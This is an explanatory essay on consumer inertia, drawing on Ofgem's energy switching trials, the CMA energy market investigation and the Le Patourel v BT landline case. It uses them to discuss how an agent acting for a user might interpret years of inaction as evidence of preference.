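# When doing nothing is a choice: what consumer inertia tells an agent about a user's preferences

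## Why people stay put, and why the reason is hard to see

Consumer inertia is the tendency of people to keep the supplier, plan or setting they already have, even when another would cost them less or suit them better. The term covers staying for any reason. Economists have studied inertia in electricity, insurance, health plans and retirement saving. The *status quo* is what a person keeps by doing nothing. A *default* is the option that takes effect when a person makes no choice. It is often the status quo, but a company or government can set a different one.

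The reason people stay put matters to anyone who acts for someone else. Before changing anything, a relative who looks after a parent's bills has to decide what years of inaction mean. So does an AI agent, a program that can compare prices and change contracts for its user.

Suppose a British household has had the same supplier and the same variable electricity tariff for five years, and a comparison website now lists a deal that would save it £50 a year. Such households are common. Ofgem (2025), the energy regulator for Great Britain, surveyed 3,458 people in January and February 2025, and 30% had changed neither supplier nor tariff in five years. The share was 54% among customers with prepayment meters. Only 38% of households had a fixed electricity tariff in December 2025, according to the government's *Quarterly Energy Prices March 2026* (2026).

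The household may like its supplier. In the survey, 53% agreed that they already had a good relationship with theirs. Ofgem's *Understanding Consumers’ Energy Tariff Choices* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,235 bill payers chose between invented deals and their own real one. If a supplier with a one-star service rating offered a £300 saving, 39% of those who gave their present supplier five stars would switch, compared with 57% of those who gave theirs the lowest rating. If the rival also had five stars, the figures were 87% and 92%. These are modelled answers to hypothetical offers, but they suggest that much of the attachment is to decent service, which another company might also provide.

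The household may instead have considered switching and decided that £50 is not worth an evening of filling in forms. Among Ofgem's respondents, 48% agreed that switching takes a lot of time and effort. In the experiment, an estimated 58% would switch for £50 a year with a top-rated supplier and no exit fee, and the other 42% would not.

A customer who stays with a supplier may never have considered the alternatives, which economists call *inattention*. In the six months before the survey, 26% of respondents had compared tariffs and then stayed, which is an *active choice*, while 49% had neither compared nor switched. Both groups appear in a supplier's records as customers who didn't switch.

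A household may misjudge how much it would save by switching. Only 24% of people in the choice experiment thought it likely that fairly substantial savings were available. Some people who expect to save little are right. Of those who told Ofgem they had compared and stayed, 29% said they had found nothing cheaper. People may also distrust the switching process (26%) or the particular offer. Ofgem's experimenters found that people who understood exit fees were less put off by them, and took this as a sign of ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid options whose terms are unclear.

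The last reason is procrastination, which surveys seldom ask about. A 2017 poll by MoneySavingExpert, a British consumer-advice website, included the answer "Mean to but never get round to it", and 4% of respondents chose it. But visitors to a money-saving website are probably not representative of consumers in general.

Every reason in this list except liking the supplier is *friction*, meaning anything else that keeps a person where they are. Simply asking people which kind applies is not enough, because they hold several of these reasons at once. The shares agreeing with eight of the statements in Ofgem's survey add up to 337%, so the average respondent agreed with more than three. People are also unclear about which tariff they have. In the same survey, 62% said they were on a fixed tariff, when the official figure was 27%, so someone who reports being content with a fixed deal may not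 be on one.

### A model with two steps

If asking is unreliable, perhaps behaviour will do better. A simple model splits switching into two steps. A person must first attend, that is, notice that there is a choice and look at the alternatives. Having looked, they switch only if the gain is larger than the *switching cost*: the time, money, effort or risk they bear in changing. Let *a* be the share of customers who attend in a given year, and *s* the share of those who would switch once they attend. The stayers are the people who never looked plus the people who looked and kept what they had:

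share who stay = (1 − *a*) + *a* × (1 − *s*) = 1 − *a* × *s*

Only the product of *a* and *s* appears in the result, so very different populations can produce the same figure.

| Share who attend | Share of those who would switch | Share who stay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% |

In the top row, every customer has checked the market and nine in ten have decided to stay, so a reminder letter would achieve nothing. In the bottom row, everyone who looks leaves, and the company keeps its customers only because so few look. If a letter made them all look, the company might lose every customer.

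People who look at their options on their own initiative are unlikely to be typical. They may have looked because they already suspected there was a better deal, or because they are good at comparing options. Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2019) allowed for this in *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, a study of the American prescription-drug insurance programme for older people. Members choose among about 50 private plans, and a member who does nothing stays in the old plan for another year. Just over 10% switch annually, and the model's estimate of average attention is 32%. In the model, people with more of a hidden trait, which the researchers call acuity, are more likely to look and also choose more carefully after looking. Without that link, an analyst would assume that inattentive people would choose as well as attentive people if they looked,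 and would overestimate the benefit of getting them to look.

Even if we knew *a*, we would not know why the people who looked had stayed. Some preferred the plan they had, while others saw one they liked better by £50 but put the trouble of moving at £60. Both groups count equally in 1 − *s*. Heiss and colleagues write of the typical member that "if she does not switch, we do not observe the reason why."

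An analyst who leaves out one reason people stay put will attribute its effect to the remaining ones. Heiss and colleagues ran a version of their model without the attention step, which assumes that every member compares every plan every year. It produced an average switching cost of more than $1,000, even though premiums averaged about $550 a year and changing plans carried no fee. It is much easier to believe that many members never looked at the other plans than that they dislike paperwork that much.

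Separating the steps requires something that affects one but not the other. A letter announcing a premium increase can prompt a member to look at other plans, however good or bad those plans are. New members are useful for a different reason. They have no existing plan, so they must look at the options and have nothing to switch from. If their tastes match those of existing members, their choices show what existing members would pick without the friction. The inference depends heavily on that assumption, which no amount of data on stayers alone could confirm.

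### Habit or lasting taste

Following the same people for several years helps, but it raises a second problem. Customers who had supplier A last year are much more likely than others to have A this year. Having A last year may have made them more likely to keep it, because leaving is a nuisance or because A is now familiar. Or they may have preferred A in both years, in which case the earlier choice did not cause the later one.

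Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gave economists their standard treatment of the problem. Under *state dependence*, a past event changes the preferences, prices or constraints that a person faces afterwards. Under *heterogeneity*, people differ in lasting ways that the analyst cannot measure, and past behaviour only helps to reveal those differences. A *persistent taste* for one supplier is a form of heterogeneity. Heckman explained the contrast with urns of red and black balls, from which each person draws a ball in every period and puts it back. In one version, people have urns with different mixes that never change. A run of reds helps an observer guess which urn a person has, but has no effect on the next draw. In another version, everyone's urn starts with the same mix, and more red balls are added each time a person draws a red one.

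Stable differences in preference can produce the same two-year records as inertia. Suppose half of all households prefer supplier A and choose it with probability 0.9 every year, while the other half prefer B and choose A with probability 0.1. No choice affects the next one. Of the households that had A last year, 82% have it again this year, while only 18% of those that had B have moved to A. This looks like strong inertia, but there is no friction. Now suppose instead that all households are identical, pick a supplier by coin toss in the first year, and stay with it the next year with probability 0.82 because switching is a chore. Two years of records from this population would match the first set exactly.

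A third year separates them. Consider the households that had B and then A. If tastes are behind everything, these households are as likely to be B-leaners as A-leaners, and half of them will have A in year three. If the chore is behind everything, 82% will. This is why researchers need individual histories and cannot make do with a snapshot, a result that Heckman credits to work by Bates and Neyman in 1951 on accident proneness. (Does one accident make the next more likely, or are some people accident-prone?)

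In real data, tastes also drift. Heckman represents this with another urn, whose contents are partly replaced at random after each draw, whatever colour was drawn. A taste that fades slowly can look very much like a habit. In Heckman's own data on married women's employment, methods that handled heterogeneity badly greatly overstated the effect of past work on present work. Later researchers found that the correction depends on assumptions about how tastes drift. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* reports that when Hyslop, in 1999, allowed the error term to include shocks that die away over several periods, the importance of heterogeneity fell substantially.

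State dependence, in which a past choice affects the present one, can also come from learning rather than friction. A household that has had five years of correct bills knows something about its supplier that it doesn't know about any rival, which is a sensible reason to stay. Separating habit from lasting taste therefore doesn't separate bad reasons for staying from good ones.

### Revealed preference and status quo bias

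Economists have traditionally bypassed this problem by inferring preferences from choices. Under the principle of *revealed preference*, the option a person picks from a known set is the one they rank highest. By this reasoning, the household has preferred its tariff to the alternatives for five years in a row.

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) tests that assumption with a questionnaire of invented decisions, given to 486 students. In one, the student has inherited a sum of money and must choose among several investments. Some students read that the inheritance was cash. Others read that much of it was already in one of the investments, and that taxes and broker's fees for changing were insignificant. Across a range of decisions, students picked an option more often when it was already in place, which should have made no difference if only the merits of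 the options counted. Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolate that an option half of people would choose on neutral terms would be chosen by 59% if it were the status quo, and that one of four equally popular options would rise from 25% to 38.5%. The effect was weaker when a student had a strong preference and stronger when there were more options.

The result has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the scenarios in a preregistered study of about 600 Americans. They found the effect in three, but not in a question about the colour of a car.

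*Status quo bias* is a narrower idea than inertia. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that staying with an option doesn't prove bias, since strong and unchanging preferences can always explain it. To show bias in real decisions, they compared old and new members of Harvard University's staff health plans. Only about 3% of employees changed plan each year. Among those aged 32 to 41, 33.0% of people who had enrolled before 1980 had the long-established Blue Cross plan, against 12.4% of people who had enrolled in 1985 or 1986. If the two groups wanted the same things, most of the earlier enrollees in Blue Cross had stayed in a plan they would not have picked as new members.

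Longtime members and new arrivals may not have wanted the same things. Blue Cross let members choose their own doctor, so a person who had seen one doctor for seven years had a reason to stay that a new arrival lacked. When a cheaper version of the plan with the same choice of doctors appeared in 1985, 466 members switched to it within the year. At least some of the members who seemed inert were therefore paying attention, and they may have known which features of their plan they wanted to keep.

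The more basic problem with revealed preference is that it assumes people choose "from a known set". The students had the alternatives in front of them, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser observe that in ordinary life a person may not realise there is a decision to make. A household that has never thought about its tariff has not ranked it above any other, and staying on it for five years without thinking about it is no further evidence of a preference.

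### Which reasons should count

The discussion so far has been about why the household stayed, which is a question of fact. Someone acting for the household must also decide whether that reason gives them grounds to leave the tariff alone. That is a question of value, and even a complete answer to the factual question would not settle it.

If switching supplier would save a household £50 a year, but the household would pay £60 to avoid the hassle, staying put is not a mistake. But it is almost no evidence of how much the household likes its supplier. An agent that compares the deals and fills in the forms may reduce the hassle to the equivalent of £5, and the same household, with the same tastes, would then want to switch. The agent can't remove every obstacle, since there may be an exit fee and someone will have to learn the new supplier's app.

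A household that is attached to its supplier will still be attached if an agent does the paperwork. If it pays a little extra because the supplier answers the phone, an agent that switched it to save £50 would take away something it values enough to pay for. A household that hasn't paid attention has formed no view, so the agent has no preference to respect or override. If the household is mistaken about the savings, the agent should give it the right figure. Distrust is harder to address. An agent can read the small print and report that there is no exit fee, but the household may be right to be wary, and it may be wary of the agent as well.

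The psychological explanations for status quo bias are the hardest reasons to classify. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Samuelson and Zeckhauser, citing work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, note that people also regret a bad outcome more when it follows from something they did than when the same outcome follows from doing nothing. An agent could treat that regret as an error and correct for it, but the household will still feel it if the agent moves them to a new supplier that botches the first three bills. Discounting the feeling in advance, for the household's own good, is a form of paternalism, and people who agree on why the household stayed can still disagree about whether an agent may do it.

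## British energy customers on default tariffs

A British household that has never picked an energy deal, or whose fixed deal has run out, pays its supplier's default rate, the *standard variable tariff*. This tariff has no end date, so a customer who does nothing stays on it while the supplier raises or lowers the price. In 2014 the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), to investigate the market, and in particular why customers responded so weakly to better offers. When the CMA published its final report in June 2016, about 70% of the six largest suppliers' customers were on the default tariff.

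### The two-tier market

The large suppliers sold the same gas and electricity at two price levels. People who shopped around got cheap fixed deals, and everyone else paid the default tariff. The CMA concluded that differences in cost could not explain the gap. When long-standing customers pay more than new customers for the same service, regulators call the difference a *loyalty penalty*. Between early 2012 and mid-2015, a household that bought both fuels on the default tariff and paid by direct debit could have saved an average of £205 a year, or 16% of its bill. By the end of that period, the possible saving for default customers without prepayment meters had reached about £330.

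Some companies objected that the CMA had left out things that customers care about. The CMA looked but found no feature of the default tariff that people might value substantially, and it saw no evidence that the cheapest suppliers gave worse service. It accepted that some people like to pay on receipt of a bill instead of by direct debit. When it assumed that these customers would keep paying that way, their average saving fell from 23% of the bill to 15%. Roughly a third of what they seemed to be losing may therefore have been the price of a payment method that some of them wanted.

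The CMA found plenty of evidence of inattention. In its survey of 7,000 customers, 34% had never considered switching supplier, and 36% did not know that they could change at least one of their supplier, tariff and payment method. Higher-income households were more likely to have switched supplier in the previous three years, with 35% of those with incomes above £36,000 doing so, compared with 20% of those below £18,000. The CMA reasoned that if mainly well-off households had stayed put, saving money might have mattered little to them.

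This is good evidence against the idea that people stayed because they didn't care about the money. It doesn't rule out attachment to a supplier, though, and a poorer household may also have no internet connection, or more to lose if a new supplier gets its bills wrong. The CMA's figures offer slight evidence of loyalty. In Scotland and Wales, 29% of customers had been with their supplier for more than ten years, against 21% in England, and customers there were somewhat more likely to be satisfied with their supplier and to trust it.

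The former energy regulator Littlechild (2016) argued in *Submission to Energy and Climate Change Committee* that the CMA had still made too little allowance for customers' preferences. The CMA's main calculation of savings assumed that customers would find a fixed-term deal managed online as acceptable as a variable tariff with printed bills, which Littlechild thought implausible.

### What the CMA thought customers were losing

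The CMA's best-known figure is £1.4 billion, the amount it estimated that the six large suppliers' household customers together overpaid each year, on average, between 2012 and 2015. The CMA compared the suppliers' average prices with a benchmark, the price it thought an efficient company would charge in a market that worked well. It based the benchmark on the prices of two smaller, cheaper suppliers, Ovo Energy and First Utility. Suppliers of this kind were growing fast, were exempt from some environmental and social charges, and generally made little or no profit, so the CMA adjusted the prices to represent a large, stable company with a normal profit. For households that bought both gas and electricity, the large suppliers' prices were about 9% above the adjusted benchmark.

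As a check, the CMA added up the suppliers' excess profits and the costs it considered wasteful. This method gave £720 million a year for 2007 to 2014, and about £1.1 billion for the last three years of that period.

Both figures include waste by suppliers, on the theory that suppliers with more alert customers would have had to cut their costs, so neither figure is the amount that default customers could have saved by switching. Customers also couldn't all have had the cheap deals at once. Several large suppliers told the CMA that they could price those deals so low only because some of the buyers would later roll onto the default tariff.

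Most critics attacked the benchmark. *Inactive customers and unilateral market power* (2017), an article from the economics consultancy Brattle, objects that the CMA's normal profit margin of 1.25% was well below the margins that regulators had approved elsewhere. Littlechild (2020), in *The CMA's assessment of customer detriment in the UK retail energy market*, compares the investigation with one into cement in 2014, in which the CMA's predecessor set the benchmark at the operating cost of the least efficient plant that the market needed. In energy, the CMA set it close to the cost of the most efficient suppliers. Littlechild reckons that the cement method would have shown no loss.

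One reason to treat the two industries differently is that a cement works has limited capacity, while an energy retailer can keep adding customers. Competition should therefore push energy prices towards the cheapest retailer's costs. Littlechild replies that retailers cannot grow so easily. Ovo later admitted failures in its systems and regulatory compliance going back to 2015, and some 20 small and medium suppliers had gone bust by 2020. Households had some reason in 2016 to be wary of cheap, unfamiliar suppliers.

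Littlechild also reports that Oxera, a consultancy advising one of the large suppliers, said the true figure could be anywhere between minus £700 million and £700 million a year. The CMA had redacted its report so heavily that outsiders could not check the final calculation.

Littlechild's own rough estimate was £200 million a year. Most of the reduction comes from one assumption about why people stay, which Littlechild based on trials Ofgem ran after the investigation.

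### Ofgem's letters

The CMA had recommended the trials. It pointed out that a supplier earns more from customers on the default tariff and so has a financial incentive to keep them disengaged. Ofgem therefore took powers to make suppliers participate.

Ofgem's first large trial, in the summer of 2017, tested the effect of a single letter about cheaper deals. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that analysed the results, the trial randomly assigned about 150,000 customers on default tariffs to get either no letter or one letter, under Ofgem's name or their supplier's. Over a month, about 1% of the customers without a letter switched, compared with 3.4% in the most successful group.

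In 2018 Ofgem tried something much stronger, called a collective switch. It chose customers who had been on a default tariff for at least three years. A price comparison service, energyhelpline, ran an auction among suppliers with acceptable service ratings to obtain an exclusive one-year fixed tariff. As Ofgem (2019) explains in its report on the trials, each customer then received three letters over seven weeks:

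- an announcement that the customer was on one of the most expensive types of deal and that an offer was coming, with a chance to opt out of data sharing
- a personal estimate of the saving, with the name of the new tariff and a deadline
- a reminder shortly before the deadline.

The customer's supplier had already passed details of their tariff and energy use to energyhelpline, so anyone who rang or went online needed to give only a name and postcode. Unlike the companies that switch their customers automatically, Ofgem did not switch anyone who ignored the letters.

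| Trial | Letters and offer | Switched | Switched in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, spring 2018 | Supplier's name on letters, exclusive tariff | 26.9% | 2.6% |
| First, spring 2018 | Ofgem's name on letters, exclusive tariff | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Second, autumn 2018 | Supplier's name, exclusive tariff | 24% | 3.5% |
| Second, autumn 2018 | Supplier's name, no exclusive tariff | 17.5% | 3.5% |
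| Third, early 2019 | Supplier's name, exclusive tariff | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Third, early 2019 | Supplier's name, no exclusive tariff | 24.5% | 4.5% |
| Re-contact, autumn 2018 | New letters to people who had not switched in the first trial | 14% | 2% |
| Smaller supplier, autumn 2018 | Supplier's name, exclusive tariff from a less familiar company | 19% | 4% |

The suppliers assigned customers to the groups at random, so the letters caused the differences. The three main trials were large, with 55,000 customers in the first and 105,000 in each of the others, but they had some flaws. In the first, the supplier announced a price rise while the letters were going out. The control group heard about the rise too, but the rise may have made the letters more persuasive than usual. In the second, Ofgem had to drop more than a quarter of the customers from the analysis, mostly because their supplier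 had sent energyhelpline the wrong usage figures. Ofgem also counted requests to switch without checking whether each switch went through. These flaws are far too small to explain a gap of 20 percentage points or more.

The letters reduced several kinds of friction at once by drawing attention to the tariff, putting a figure on the saving, cutting the paperwork and narrowing the choice to one deal. We therefore can't tell from the trials how much each change mattered, but some of the comparisons help. Naming an exclusive tariff added 6.5 percentage points in the second trial and 5 in the third, even though people without an exclusive offer saw their saving on energyhelpline's cheapest deal, which was usually at least as good. Having one deal to accept seems to have made the decision easier.

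The customers who switched cared about more than getting the lowest price. Ofgem's *Active Choice Collective Switch Trial* (2018) reports that in the first trial, people who took the exclusive tariff saved an average of £261, while those who took another deal through energyhelpline saved £352, though the two groups may have used different amounts of energy. In every trial, most people who switched through energyhelpline did so by phone. Littlechild was probably right that many default customers would not want to manage a deal online, but many of them were willing to leave the default tariff if they could do so by phone.

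In the trial with a smaller supplier, only 26% of the people who switched took the exclusive tariff, against about 70% in the second and third trials. One likely reason is that people didn't know the company, although Ofgem (2019) mentions in its summary of the interviews that it sold only green tariffs, which may have put some people off or attracted them. Another 24% of those who switched moved to a different tariff with their existing supplier, compared with only 11% in the first trial, which involved the same existing supplier but a better-known rival. These customers may well have liked their supplier, but they gave up its default tariff once they had looked at the alternatives. An agent that took their years of inaction to mean they liked both the supplier and the tariff would have been wrong about the tariff.

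How long customers had been on the default tariff mattered little. In the first trial, 23.1% of letter recipients who had been on it for three to six years switched, compared with 18.2% of those who had been on it for more than 12 years. If each further year were strong evidence of contentment, the second figure should be much lower. Because it is slightly lower, a long stay may still be some evidence of what customers prefer.

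### Did the other three-quarters prefer their tariff?

In Ofgem's results, about a quarter of customers switched after three letters. Littlechild infers that the other three-quarters liked their own supplier better, or at least preferred to stay put, since they knew by then that a cheaper deal was available. On this view, only the higher bills of the quarter who would have moved count as a loss, which cuts the CMA's £1.4 billion estimate to £350 million. Adjusting for what it would realistically have cost suppliers to serve those customers lowers it to about £200 million.

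Customers who did nothing after being sent the letters did not necessarily know about the offer. To know about it, they had to open the letters, read them and believe them. Still, their inaction looks much more like a decision to stay than the inaction of customers who were sent no letter. The letters removed many of the usual obstacles to switching by giving a figure for the saving, a named tariff and a phone number.

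The first trial gives a direct reason to doubt this. When the letters carried the supplier's name, 73% of customers stayed, compared with 85% when they carried Ofgem's name. Customers were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups must have liked their supplier and its tariff about equally. If staying revealed a preference, the name on the letter would have had to create that preference in 12% of customers. It is much more likely that people were more willing to open or trust a letter from their own supplier, as interviews suggested. Part-way through the trial, Ofgem began sending some of its own reminders in the supplier's envelopes, and 18.5% of that group switched.

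The result of Littlechild's method also depends on which trial is used. With a response of 15%, as in the Ofgem-branded group, the loss before the further adjustment would be £210 million instead of £350 million. If the single-letter trial of 2017 were used, more than 96% of customers would count as preferring to stay, and the loss would fall almost to zero.

Ofgem's re-contact trial is further evidence against treating silence as a decision to stay. About six months after the first trial, Ofgem had new letters with a new offer sent to some of the people who had not switched. Of these, 14% switched, compared with 2% of similar people who were not sent the new letters. Some may have changed their minds or found the new offer better. But when interviewers asked people in this trial about the earlier letters, only a handful remembered them. Some of the others may have read the letters and forgotten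 them, but forgetting them hardly suggests a considered decision to stay.

Combining the two rounds gives a rough estimate of how many customers repeated letters could get to switch. In the first round, 26.9% switched. If 14% of the remaining 73.1% had switched in the second, that would have added 10.2% of the original group, for a total of about 37%. The switching rates in the two control groups, which received no letters, add up to less than 5%.

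The sum is probably somewhat too high. Before the second round, Ofgem removed people who had moved house, changed tariff or opted out, and people whose first letters had not arrived. This left 13,797 of the original 25,000, although about 18,000 had not switched. If none of the people removed would have responded, the sum would be nearer 35%. Even so, a second set of letters would raise Littlechild's £350 million to about £500 million, although nobody's tastes need have changed between the two rounds.

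The interviews suggest that people stayed for different reasons. Ofgem reports that some said they were satisfied with their supplier, some thought the saving too small, and others had not had time to think about it. The first two groups had made something like an active choice, and the third had not. After later trials, interviewers also met people who had talked about their tariff with family or friends, or searched for a new one, but never got round to switching. One person who did switch had first thought the offer might be a scam and acted only after the second letter. Someone with the same suspicion who received only one letter would have looked like a satisfied customer. The interviews show what kinds of reasons people had, but not how common each was.

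Opt-outs might seem to offer a cleaner signal, since a customer had to do something to register one. There were very few:

- 31 among 50,000 customers in the first trial
- 370 among 100,000 in the second
- 510 among 100,000 in the third
- none in the two smaller trials.

Ofgem concluded that customers were happy for their supplier to share their data, but this conclusion has the same flaw as Littlechild's argument. A person who threw away the first letter unopened did not opt out and did not switch. Ofgem would count that person as happy with the data transfer, and Littlechild would count them as preferring their supplier, but throwing away a letter shows neither. Ofgem had also left out people who had already refused marketing from their supplier, who were probably the most likely to object.

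One set of supplier-branded letters in the first trial raised switching by about 24 percentage points, so friction had kept at least that share of long-term default customers from switching. Two sets would raise that minimum to roughly a third. However, the letters set a deadline and stressed that the offer was exclusive, and some people who would have been content to stay may have switched under that pressure. This seems unlikely to be true of many of them, because most switchers saved a substantial amount, £299 on average in the first trial.

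The trials don't show whether the remaining two-thirds chose to keep their tariff or ignored the letters. In the two-step model, the letters raised the share of customers who looked at their options, but not to 100%, and nobody measured that share. Ofgem could have separated the two groups by adding a reply slip on which customers could say that they had seen the offer and wanted to stay. An agent whose user has not answered a message is in much the same position as Ofgem, and how far it should revise its view of the user's preferences depends on how likely the user was to have read the message.

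### Default tariffs and the price cap in 2026

The CMA capped prices only for customers with prepayment meters, because they had fewer deals to choose from, and decided against a general limit on default prices. One member of its panel dissented and called for a wider temporary cap. Politicians also wanted a wider cap, often citing the £1.4 billion. Parliament passed a law in July 2018 to cap default tariffs, and since January 2019 Ofgem has limited what suppliers may charge on them per unit of energy and as a daily standing charge.

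The cap was supposed to be temporary. Ofgem's 2019 announcement of the third trial's results, *Record numbers of people save money*, gives 2023 as the latest date for lifting it. It is still in force in December 2026. It rose by 4% in October and, according to Ofgem's *Energy price cap to rise by 26% from January 2027*, will rise again for the first three months of 2027. Octopus Energy's *Energy prices to rise 26% in January* puts the new level at £2,166 a year for a typical household with gas and electricity, an increase of £443.

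A price cap changes how much customers lose by staying on a default tariff, and so what staying may indicate about their preferences. *Fuelling Fairness*, a consultancy report, credits the cap with reducing the loyalty penalty between 2019 and 2021, and describes a significant share of customers who stay because they trust their supplier to treat them fairly. With a regulator limiting the price, that trust is more reasonable than it was in 2015, and not looking at other tariffs costs less. But in the third trial, which took place after the cap came in, nearly 30% of the customers who got the full set of letters still switched, saving £263 on average. The cap then still left savings about as large as in the first trial, so the result doesn't show what customers would do when there is little to gain.

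The amount a household could save by switching also changes every few months, as the price cap and the available fixed deals go up or down. A household that stayed on a default tariff may have had little reason to switch in one quarter and a good reason in the next, but its record would show the same inaction in both.

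## The BT landline case: did customers choose to stay?

Littlechild argued that energy customers who stayed put after three letters must have preferred to stay. In *Le Patourel v BT*, a British court had to decide a similar question about people who bought a home landline from BT, the former state telephone monopoly, on a contract that covered only line rental and calls. Some of them, the voice-only customers, had no broadband. Others, the split purchasers, had broadband under a separate contract with BT or another company. By then, most British homes bought the two services in a bundle, at a lower price.

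### Ofcom's review and the £7 cut

Ofcom, the communications regulator, let its controls on BT's retail landline prices lapse in 2006. In 2009 it removed the remaining regulation of BT's retail telephone services because it had concluded that the market was competitive. By February 2017 it had changed its mind. *The review of the market for standalone landline telephone services* (2017), which set out Ofcom's provisional findings, reported that line rental had risen by 25% to 49% after inflation in seven years, while the wholesale cost of providing a line had fallen by up to 26%. About 2.9 million households bought a landline outside a bundle. BT served more than 70% of that market, and the other large suppliers had raised their prices too.

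Ofcom's explanation was largely that these customers were inert. It reported that 70% of them had never switched provider or considered switching. It also found that 43% were aged 75 or over, compared with 4% of people who bought landline and broadband together. Ofcom wrote that their loyalty was leading to ever higher prices, but it seems to have used "loyalty" to mean only that they stayed.

Ofcom proposed cutting BT's line rental by £5 to £7 a month. BT then offered its own cut, and Ofcom accepted it without making final findings. From 1 April 2018 voice-only customers paid £7 a month less, and BT agreed to limit later increases to inflation. Split purchasers got no reduction, only a yearly statement of their spending. In its closing statement, *Review of the market for standalone landline telephone services* (2017), Ofcom said it had been most concerned about people without broadband.

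### Excessive but not unfair

Justin Le Patourel then sued BT for damages on behalf of about 3.7 million customers. The collective action included all eligible customers unless they opted out. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court whose panels combine legal and economic expertise, heard the case between January and March 2024.

British competition law forbids a dominant company to charge unfair prices, and the tribunal applied a two-stage test. It first worked out the price of the service in a competitive market. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Executive Summary of Judgment Handed-Down on 19 December 2024* (2024) puts BT's cost per line at £13.75 a month in 2015/16, and the benchmark at £15.90 after adding a reasonable profit. BT took in an average of £21.86, which was 37.5% above the benchmark. Over the seven years of the claim, the excess ranged from 25% to 49.9%. Le Patourel's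 experts had put it at between 68% and 96%, while BT's expert had calculated a benchmark above BT's price.

At the second stage, the tribunal decided that the excess was not unfair. It gave weight to the excess being far smaller than Le Patourel had alleged, and to the wide range of prices and profit margins among companies selling bundles. It also thought that BT's customers got value that the cost calculation had missed. Some of this value came from features such as British call centres, nuisance-call blocking and a repair guarantee. The rest came from the BT brand, and much of the evidence that customers valued the brand was that they had stayed with BT.

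### From staying to loyalty

The Court of Appeal's *Justin Le Patourel v BT Group PLC & Anor (II)* (2025) sets out the tribunal's reasoning on this point at length. BT argued that its customers could leave, and many did, so anyone who stayed must have put a positive value on the landline for as long as they stayed. Le Patourel's barrister replied that the ability to switch had nothing to do with value.

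The tribunal took a position between the two. It reasoned that what customers pay cannot show that a price is fair if they have nowhere else to go. When customers can leave, it may be possible to infer that those who stay have actively chosen to because they value the product or the brand, but this depended on whether they were inert.

The tribunal then asked whether the stayers had "made a positive or deliberate choice to stay" or were simply disengaged. It accepted that if they were disengaged, their staying would not be evidence of value. It added that engagement made it possible to infer that a customer had stayed because of the brand, but did not prove it.

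Each side called an expert on consumer behaviour. Professor Loomes, for Le Patourel, argued from behavioural economics findings about consumers in general, and expressly did not claim that BT's landline customers were unusually vulnerable. Dr Hunt, for BT, analysed how engaged these particular customers were, taking into account that the voice-only group was older. Because Loomes argued from general findings, the claim relied little on the customers' age, which had been central to Ofcom's concern.

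The Competition Appeal Tribunal looked at how engaged customers had been before they switched, why they switched, what might have stopped the others, and what kind of event, or trigger, might make a customer reconsider. It was most struck by how many people were leaving. Ofcom had thought that about 1% of these customers switched in a year, but the tribunal put the average at about 15% a year between 2014 and 2021. BT had more than 3 million standalone customers in 2015 and around a million in 2022.

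Ofcom similarly noted, in a footnote to its consultation, that the number of standalone landline customers was falling by 15% to 20% a year. Some of that decline must have been due to deaths, given the customers' ages, but it is still hard to reconcile with a switching rate of 1%. It is consistent with the finding that 70% had never considered switching, because a survey of standalone customers missed anyone who had already moved to a bundle. Each year, the customers most willing to move left the group Ofcom was describing.

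Split purchasers already paid for broadband and could have had both services for less in a bundle, so the tribunal found it "especially odd" that more of them had not done so. Its explanation was that they preferred to stay with a supplier they had known for a long time, and so put some value on BT. It conceded that both experts were speculating to a degree, but thought that the evidence favoured BT. It concluded that a substantial number of those who stayed "probably did so out of a sense of loyalty to a brand". They were not generally inert, because most of them eventually switched.

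### What leaving in 2019 says about 2016

A customer who left BT in 2019 could almost certainly have left in 2016. The departures are therefore good evidence that BT's customers were not trapped, but much weaker evidence that those who left had thought about leaving in earlier years.

The tribunal found that most people who left did so as part of a long-term shift from separate contracts to bundles, not in reaction to BT's prices. A woman might have kept her BT landline until 2019, then bought a bundle because she wanted broadband. In the years before, she may have compared landline deals and liked BT's best, or she may never have looked at one. She would have left at the same time in either case.

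The tribunal's figures can't distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose that each year something prompts 15% of customers to look at the alternatives, that everyone who looks leaves, and that the other 85% don't think about it. After seven years, 68% would have left, reducing 3 million customers to just under 1 million, which is close to what happened to BT. Most of these customers eventually switch, but those who stay in a given year haven't chosen to. BT's records would look the same if every customer instead reviewed the landline every year and 15% decided each time that they would rather have a bundle.

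A rate of 15% a year is also not especially high. It is not far above the rate in the Medicare drug programme, where Heiss and colleagues found widespread inattention.

BT raised its prices several times between 2014 and January 2017, and more of these customers would probably have left if they had checked their options every year. The Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted that BT knew it could raise prices more freely for them than for customers with bundles. But loyal customers also put up with price rises, so the weak response to BT's increases is only slight evidence of inattention.

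Brand loyalty has a more specific problem as an explanation, because BT also sold bundles and a loyal customer could have moved to one. Some split purchasers had both of their separate contracts with BT, and loyalty to the company cannot explain why they kept both when a single contract would have cost less. In Ofgem's trial with a smaller energy supplier, about a quarter of the customers who switched away from the default tariff stayed with the same supplier. The tribunal's finding was about customers liking BT, which is separate from liking the contract they had with it.

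Le Patourel raised a version of this point on appeal. The Court of Appeal answered that standalone customers seemed to care more about the brand than bundle customers did, and cited evidence that they valued a reliable line more. That may be so, but Le Patourel argued that BT sold bundle customers what was in substance the same landline. If that is right, a person who wanted a reliable BT line could have bought one for less in a bundle. Some split purchasers may have had a good reason to keep the contracts apart, such as preventing a broadband dispute from affecting their telephone, but that would show a preference for separate contracts rather than loyalty to BT.

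The tribunal had evidence beyond customers' silence. It considered their willingness to recommend BT, and Ofcom surveys about how reliable and trustworthy people found their landline service. It treated these sources with caution, but satisfied customers do have a reason to stay, and ignoring their satisfaction would also have been wrong. Satisfaction alone, though, doesn't show that a customer has considered paying less, because someone can be happy with a landline without knowing what other providers charge.

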